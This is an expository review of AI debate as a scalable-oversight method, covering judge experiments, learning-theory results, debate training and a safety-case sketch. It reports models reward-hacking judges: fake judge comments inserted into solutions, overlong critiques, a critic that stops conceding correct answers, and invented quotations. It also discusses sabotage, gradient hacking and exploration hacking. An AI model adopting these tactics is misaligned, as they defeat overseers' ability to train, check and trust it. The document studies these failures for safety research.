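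| Judges | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The paper's abstract gives a figure of 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views, which is the gap between their final scores under debate and consultancy. Debate itself improved their accuracy by 6.9 points, about as much as it improved the sceptics' accuracy.

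Consultancy did badly because judges often followed the consultant whether it was right or wrong. When the consultant argued against a judge's first answer, the judge gave it up about 75 percent of the time if it was wrong and about 51 percent of the time if it was right. The truth had some advantage even with only one speaker, but not enough to protect judges who had started out right. Judges with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 8.6 percent of debate sessions and 22.9 percent of consultancy sessions.

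Carro and colleagues (October 2026) removed the advantage of a hidden source. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns of at most 100 words each. About half the judges began with a false general belief. For example, someone who thought supersonic airliners had never existed would be likely to accept a false statement about American policy on them.

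| What the judges did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then took a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then took a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in the second, fourth and fifth rows are statistically significant. The study's 507 human judgments are split across five experiments, so each row is based on far fewer.

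The jump from 41.3 to 57.6 percent also overstates how much debate helped. On a two-choice question, a group that starts at 41 percent would rise towards 50 if everyone guessed again. The consultancy group started at about 50, so guessing again would not have raised its score. Debate still took its group past 50 percent, but those judges were wrong more than 40 percent of the time at the end. Judges' confidence helps identify the more accurate verdicts. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61 percent of all verdicts after the debate were right, compared with 75 percent of those from judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Judges were that confident in only about 28 percent of verdicts.

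### When debate helps a weaker model

Developers would prefer to use models as judges, because training takes more verdicts than people can supply. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though that drop could be due to chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3 to 47.5. The stronger judges probably knew most of the facts already, so the debates gave them little new information.

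The experimenters also instructed some judges to hold a false general belief. Under this instruction, debate lowered the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that were right from 13 to 8 percent, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4 to 20 percent. It's hard to know how far these results apply to real beliefs, because the instructions asked the judge both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

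Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions that predict when debate will work. Their judges saw everything the debaters saw. One model, the proposer, attempted a programming problem or a puzzle about patterns in coloured grids. A second copy of that model, the critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. No model had to argue for an answer it would have rejected, so the comparison condition is a fairer baseline than ordinary consultancy.

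Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. Suppose 60 percent of solutions are correct and a judge approves everything. Its accuracy is 60 percent, but its macro-F1 is 37.5, the average of 75 for the correct solutions and 0 for the incorrect ones. They also read samples of the judges' reasoning. The last two columns below show how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the solution for itself.

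| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate, points | Checked, no critic | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Grids | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Grids | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

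Debate helped in the first three pairings. In those, the critic could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge could from the solution alone, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized what the critic had said. Because the two conditions were either both met or both unmet, the experiment can't show which matters more. The three successful pairings were also the most capable. The gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

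Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions, which matters for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for producing it. The critic's opening statement produced all of the benefit. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, the successful judges gave the same verdict in 94 to 99 percent of cases. In the 2018 theorem, each extra round lets the judge settle harder problems, but these judges gained nothing measurable after the first criticism. Longer debates might still help on problems that a single objection doesn't settle.

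### What happens as the gap grows

The weaker model in these trials is usually only somewhat weaker, while scalable oversight is meant for much larger gaps. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how debate would do across them. They rated models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A player rated D points below an opponent should win with probability

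1/(1 + 10^(D/400)),

so a player 400 points behind should win about one game in 11. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They then treated debate as a contest in which the judge wins by choosing the right answer and the debaters win if the judge chooses the wrong one, and gave each model separate ratings in the two roles.

On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading a given judge. Engels and colleagues find this encouraging because a model that specialized in judging might remain effective against very persuasive debaters. But on one of the four sets of questions, a judge's general ability made little difference either.

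They also considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step must succeed, so if two steps each succeed 70 percent of the time, the chain succeeds only 49 percent of the time. They estimate that, with the best number of steps, debate succeeds 51.7 percent of the time across a gap of 400 points, compared with 50 percent for a judge who tosses a coin, and that it succeeds less often across larger gaps.

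Debate did much better than the other three oversight games that Engels and colleagues studied, where the estimates were between 9.4 and 13.5 percent. But a random player almost never wins those games, so the comparison overstates debate's advantage. The exact figures are also uncertain, because the study used 20 questions from each set and its models' ratings spanned only 274 points. The estimates for a 400-point gap therefore assume that straight lines fitted to the data continue beyond its range.

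### Discussion without a judge

Some systems called "multi-agent debate" have no judge. Several models answer a question, read one another's answers, answer again and then vote. No model has to defend a position, and none wins or loses. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that such discussion should not change the average chance of a right answer.

In their mathematical model, each participant assigns a weight to every answer and chooses an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, each participant adds 1 to an answer's weight for every participant that gave that answer. Suppose five copies of an AI model start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each has a 60 percent chance of being right.

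1. On average, three of the five copies give the right answer and two give the wrong one.
2. The average new weights are therefore 6 and 4, and the chance of a right answer is still 60 percent.
3. In a lucky round all five are right. The weights become 8 and 2, and the chance rises to 80 percent.
4. In an unlucky round only one is right. The weights become 4 and 6, and the chance falls to 40 percent.

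On average, the lucky and unlucky rounds balance exactly. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Each discussion still converges, because five new answers matter less as the weights grow. But the level where it settles depends on chance in the early rounds, so the same five copies could start again and settle at a different level.

The improvement comes from voting. When the five copies answer independently, the majority is right about 68 percent of the time. After one round of discussion, this falls to about 67 percent, because the copies have influenced one another and tend to make the same mistakes.

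Choi and colleagues tested this with groups of five copies of two small models on seven sets of questions. The table shows average accuracy when every copy could see all the others' answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of discussion, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of discussion, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

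The average accuracy of the individual copies stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts.

The theorem assumes that participants count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a wrong answer persuades exactly as well as a right one. It shows that exchanging views adds nothing on average unless the participants can recognize a better argument. Judged debate relies on right answers being more persuasive than wrong ones, so the theorem doesn't show that debate before a judge is useless. When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop any copy from abandoning a right answer, five rounds of discussion brought Qwen2.5-7B to 83 percent. Many groups had therefore found the right answer and failed to keep it.

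Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then discuss it. A copy that was alone in having the right answer gave it up 25.8 percent of the time, while a copy that was alone in having the wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7 percent of the time. Requiring the panel to agree reduced its accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. In panels of different models with different assigned personalities, however, members in the minority moved towards the truth more often than away from it.

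### How far three rounds are from an equilibrium

To confirm an honest equilibrium by experiment, researchers would have to show that no other strategy does better than honesty, including strategies nobody has thought of. A debate of three short rounds between models that follow instructions tests only one or two ways of arguing. Researchers can still get evidence from such debates by making the debaters more persuasive and seeing whether judges reach the true answer more or less often. They can also change one debater's strategy and see whether that debater wins more often.

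Khan and colleagues tried the first. Each debater wrote up to 16 versions of a speech, and another model chose the one most likely to persuade the judge. In a tournament of 20 debaters, arguing for the right answer was an advantage that grew with a debater's persuasiveness, so more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. With consultants, persuasiveness made the judge less accurate, because it helped those defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones.

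This is some of the best evidence for the conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But 16 versions are a small search compared with the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, where the program tried 10,000 continuations before each move. The debaters in the tournament also had a hidden text and a program that exposed false quotations. In a different set-up, Engels and colleagues found that more capable debaters made little difference to the judge in either direction.

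Liu and colleagues tried the second approach with detective stories. Two models accused different suspects, one guilty and one innocent, while keeping to the facts of the story. The experimenters then left one side's speeches unchanged and rewrote the other side's later speeches in one of four styles, each meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgment: leaning on information from early in the debate, using logical fallacies, using technical jargon or being long-winded. Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit.

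On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. Participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others, but only 88 people identified it.

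For these judges, two debaters who both argue plainly are not in equilibrium, since either would win more often by changing style. The equilibrium could still be honest, because the debater with the right answer can use jargon too, and if both do, the effects might cancel out. Liu and colleagues changed only one debater's style at a time, so their results don't show whether this happens.

They also selected the manipulations in advance, keeping a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. Without this selection, the average effect of such rhetoric may be smaller. But a debater that learns from verdicts would select in a similar way, with far more attempts.

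Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when that debater spoke second. Speaking order may be another weakness that debaters could exploit. However, there were only four stories, and the order was the same in every version of a story, so some of the difference may come from two of the stories being easier.

An average over questions that experimenters chose can also fail to show what a strong debater would do. Carro and colleagues point out that their debaters defended assigned statements, so the results apply to typical claims, not the worst ones.

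## Does training reach the honest equilibrium? Theory and experiments to 2026

The 2018 proposal is to train debaters on the judge's verdicts, which none of those experiments did. The equilibrium theorems show that, under certain conditions, debaters who can't do better by changing strategy will mostly give correct answers, but not that training will bring debaters to that equilibrium.

Players can circle an equilibrium without reaching it, as best-reply players do in matching pennies. Over a full cycle, though, each player shows heads half the time, so their average play matches the equilibrium even though their current play never does. The main convergence theorems for learning in games are about averages of this kind.

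### Learning without regret

A player's regret is the difference between what they earned and what they would have earned by making the best single choice every time, against the same moves by the opponent. Suppose Alice wins at matching pennies when the coins match. She wins 40 of 100 rounds, and Bob shows heads in 58 of them. Always showing heads would have won her 58 rounds, so her regret is 18. In symbols, regret after T rounds is

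max over k of Σ u(k, yₜ) − Σ u(xₜ, yₜ),

where xₜ and yₜ are the two players' moves in round t, u is the payoff and k is any single choice. A learning method has no regret if the average regret per round shrinks to zero whatever the opponent does.

One such method keeps a running total of what each option would have earned so far, adds random noise to the totals, and picks the option with the highest result. Without the noise, an opponent could predict the choice and beat it every time.

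Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire showed in 1999 that if both players of a zero-sum game use no-regret methods, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

1. Let g be the amount per round that Alice wins from Bob. Since her regret is small, no single choice would have earned her more than g + ε against Bob's average play.
2. Since Bob's regret is small, no single choice would have cut his payments below g − ε against Alice's average play.
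3. If they now play their averages against each other, Alice wins between g − ε and g + ε. Neither can gain more than 2ε by changing strategy.

In debate, the options are arguments, and there are far too many to list. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how to keep regret low anyway. With N possible arguments, the regret after T rounds is at most proportional to √(T ln N). If each argument is a string of 1,000 binary digits, N is 2^1000, but ln N is only about 693. Ignoring the constant factor, the bound on average regret per round falls to 0.1 after about 69,000 rounds.

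Chen and colleagues avoid checking every argument by assuming an oracle, standing in for a capable AI model, that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far, with some noise added. This is a strong assumption, because no feasible debater can find the winning reply to an obfuscated argument.

Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, use the fact that most strings of words are worthless as arguments. They suppose that a small hidden set of r arguments always score higher than any argument outside it. Their algorithm starts with one argument and keeps adding best replies, which always belong to the hidden set, so it never has to explore the rest. The bound on regret depends on r instead of N, even for a stricter kind of regret that compares a player's choices with every rule for swapping one argument for another. But the hidden set needn't have anything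 to do with truth. Buzaglo and colleagues give the set of grammatical sentences as an example, and grammatical sentences can be false.

Both papers assume fixed payoffs and, as Lechner and colleagues point out, take the equilibrium answer to be correct, so their results offer no protection against a judge's systematic errors. The results also apply to average play over all of training, while a developer would normally keep only the final model. If the debaters are still cycling when training ends, the final model's play may be far from that average.

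### Debaters who don't know the judge

Real debaters have to work out from the verdicts what the judge accepts. In each round of Lechner and colleagues' theory, a question arrives, Alice proposes "yes" or "no", she and Bob exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters start with only a list of possible judges. Nobody tells them the correct answer, which is the one Alice could defend against every reply. A single verdict can differ from that answer if Bob misses a reply that would have beaten Alice.

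Bob's goal then matters a great deal. Suppose the same question comes up in every round, and Alice has two possible arguments. After one, the judge gives the correct answer whatever Bob says, and after the other, the judge believes Bob. If Alice guesses, she has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If Bob always agrees with her, she then wins every round and never discovers her mistake. If he always objects, she loses, tries something else and makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

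If Bob only wants to limit his worst-case losses, he has no reason to object, because in the worst case Alice plays perfectly and he loses every round whatever he does. Lechner and colleagues therefore count a loss toward Bob's regret only if Alice's case in that round could have been refuted. They prove that the number of wrong answers is then at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets. When Alice gives a wrong answer, either she loses the round, which adds to her regret, or Bob loses a round he could have won, which adds to his.

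Even with this goal, opponents can fail to learn an answer that cooperative debaters would learn after one round. In another of the theory's examples, the judge always gets one recurring question right, whatever the debaters argue. Both debaters know that the answer to every other question is "no". But Alice has to choose between two arguments for it and can't tell which will survive an attack, so she can't guarantee that she will lose fewer than half of those rounds. By this worst-case standard, she does as well as possible even if she also guesses afresh each time the recurring question comes up. If no other question comes up, she is wrong half the time forever. Cooperative debaters would be wrong at most once, because they would learn the answer from the first verdict.

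If Alice remembered that verdict, she would do just as well in the worst case and would also avoid the mistakes. The example therefore shows only that the competitive goal allows debaters not to learn. It doesn't show that the goal makes them fail. Cooperation is also difficult to train, because the cooperative debaters in the theory share the goal of giving correct answers, and a developer who can't check the answers can't directly reward that goal.

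Wrong verdicts do more damage in debate than in ordinary learning. Let d be the smallest upper bound on mistakes that cooperative debaters can guarantee when every verdict follows the judge's true standard. Lechner and colleagues prove that, for some classes of judge, k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k.

Suppose the question is whether any of 40 documents proves a claim. At most one does, and each debate can show the judge two of them. With a perfect judge, 20 debates are enough to show every document. If the debaters alternate between "yes" and "no" during those debates, they make 10 mistakes, so d is 10. Now suppose the judge overlooks the decisive document the first five times it comes up. The debaters have to show each document six times before they can be sure, and until then they have little evidence about the answer. On average they make about 50 mistakes.

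When a learner sees the correct answer after each round, k wrong labels lead to only about k mistakes plus a smaller term. With d = 10 and k = 1,000, that is 1,000 mistakes plus a term of the order of 100, compared with about 10,000 in debate in the worst case, when the wrong verdicts come at the most harmful moments. Lechner and colleagues also give a strategy, based on a majority vote among 4k copies of the best learner, that makes at most 16dk mistakes on average for any class of judge.

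### Training against a weaker judge

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, were the first to show that training language models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. They trained a small Llama model against copies of itself on questions about stories the judge couldn't read. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no similar gain. But they assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the debaters couldn't learn to choose the right one.

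Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the debater choose. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model's verdicts serve as the reward. Reward hacking is earning that reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics and left the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, unchanged. On its own, the judge solved about two-thirds of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

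Alice writes a solution, Bob criticizes it, and the judge decides whether Alice's final answer is right. The judge votes eight times, and each player's reward is their share of the votes. One model plays both parts and learns from both. In the single-player baseline, the judge sees only Alice's solution. In a third condition, a program rewards Alice for matching the known answer, which gives a rough ceiling on performance. In the other two conditions, Kenton and colleagues used the known answers only to measure the results.

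| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, with Alice's solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge, after a debate | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. The absolute gain is only about two points, based on three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with known answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9 percent probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's, but they warn that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

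The difference after the peak matters more, because on tasks without known answers a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training there. Baseline accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, but accuracy with debate levelled off near its peak.

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who accepts 65 of the correct solutions and 10 of the incorrect ones scores 0.63. If Alice learns to win over the judge, who then accepts 69 of the correct solutions and 27 of the incorrect ones, Alice's average reward rises but the judge's score drops to 0.20. During training, the judge's score fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer with debate.

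The baseline model used crude methods, inserting comments into its solutions that were written as if they came from the judge or from Bob. These comments appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions by 30 percent of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60 percent. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, Alice didn't develop these habits, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

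To see whether the debaters had settled, Kenton and colleagues matched versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different stages of training, because the win rate between current versions can stay steady while both change at the same pace. Alice improved for about the first 40 percent of training and Bob for about the first 25 percent. After that, neither got consistently better against the other, and there was no clear sign of cycling. This is some of the most direct evidence that debate training can settle, but it doesn't rule out a better strategy that training didn't find.

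Alice's starting point made little difference to her peak accuracy. When the experimenters instructed her to give wrong answers, her accuracy began much lower but rose to a similar peak, and she ended up ignoring the instruction. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to change than one merely following a prompt.

### Critics who win by length

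In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he eventually won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. One likely reason is that Alice learns from differences in reward. She can learn to prefer correct solutions if they win 20 percent of the time and wrong ones win 5 percent, but not if Bob beats every solution.

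The main experiments therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized longer ones. That kept the game balanced but may have stopped Bob from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

Even with the limit, Bob wasn't honest. He pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems. His instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded because he got more reward when Alice lost. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this. They plan to keep only Alice's first answer, and they compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues the case whatever the facts. For their purpose, only Alice's answers need to be right, but an honest equilibrium would require Bob to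 be honest too.

It's also unclear how easily this judge can be persuaded of the truth. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the known answers to reward Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict. Bob learned to do this only slowly, although another version of Bob learned to recognize correct solutions reasonably well, so knowing the truth was not enough to persuade the judge. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to give a clear signal, or too hard to change.

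Letting Alice reply to Bob in a further round helped when the judge was weaker and had to answer in fewer than 50 words without reasoning first. It kept the judge more reliable and brought Alice's accuracy almost up to the level she reached with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference. The reply helped the weaker judge even though the arguments got worse, with Bob making up quotations and Alice answering with capital letters and accusations.

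Kenton and colleagues compare their results with concurrent work by Wells and others (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. In that experiment Alice's accuracy also rose, but the critic learned to raise spurious objections and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In longer debates, the critic agreed with a solution at first, then denounced it in the last turn, when Alice could no longer reply.

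Kenton and colleagues explain the contrast by suggesting that the model in the other experiment could already solve most of its problems and judge most solutions before training. They think this is why its developers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text). Their own model still had to learn to solve the problems and criticize solutions. They also used more capable models and harder problems. These differences may well matter, but critics with no word limit exploited the judge in their preliminary runs too. The word limit could therefore explain part of the contrast, and no experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time.

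It's also uncertain whether the critic has to learn. Kenton and colleagues found that debates with an unchanging critic did no better than the baseline. But they also cite Gould and others (2026), who selected the best of many attempts instead of training the models and found that improving the critic added little.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models in prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to prevent obfuscated arguments. They used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long texts. Training never stabilized. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60 percent without improving, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero. The subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

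Guan and Hou conclude that models may not be able to learn from incentives that work at equilibrium, and that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. The first point is sound, but the experiment is too small to establish the second. In the main run, they updated the prover only about 20 times in 100 iterations. They also trained the estimator to match a separate model's answers instead of training it on the protocol's own rewards. The prover couldn't yet write relevant subclaims, so the experiment is a poor test of whether good provers would converge.

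### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. UK AISI sketched one in 2025 for an AI agent that might sabotage the research it does inside an AI company. The argument is that debate training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, that the agent's answers at that equilibrium are mostly correct, that continued training keeps them mostly correct during use, and that the few remaining errors can't do unacceptable harm. If training stopped somewhere else, a proof about the equilibrium would not apply to the agent.

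UK AISI divides the claim about convergence into three parts. Models of feasible size must be able to play an approximate equilibrium. Training must have reached a local equilibrium, where no small change to either model would increase its reward. This local equilibrium must also be approximately global, so that no large change would increase either model's reward by much. A developer can support the second part by observing that further training brings little improvement. The third is harder to support, because a debater that gains nothing by adjusting its usual arguments might still gain a lot from a completely different one.

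Training could get stuck in such a place by accident, and UK AISI has no good evidence against this. Training could also take too long. A model may know something from long experience with similar cases, and turning that knowledge into step-by-step arguments might require enormous trees of subclaims. A very capable model might also manipulate its own training by exploiting its knowledge of how training changes it. UK AISI calls this gradient hacking and assumes that the agent in its sketch can't do it.

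The obstacle UK AISI worries about most is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. Suppose a counterargument would win nine debates out of ten, but the model never uses it because it doesn't want people to learn of it. No verdict rewards the counterargument, and the reward levels off as it would at a real equilibrium. As with Putnam's machine, no one can tell from the record whether the last answer is final. Having earlier and later versions of the debaters compete wouldn't reveal the problem either, because they would all avoid the same argument.

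UK AISI suggests several ways to look for unexplored strategies. A developer could freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If he can't reduce her reward much, she probably hasn't been holding back good arguments. A developer could also sample many answers from a trusted model and see how much better the best one does, which gives a minimum for what the debater should have found. But UK AISI says nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee, and calls this a major gap in the argument.

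Such a guarantee would also be only as good as the judge. Bob explored successfully and found that long critiques earned him more, but Alice's accuracy collapsed. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find that source's flaws unless something in the training prevents it.
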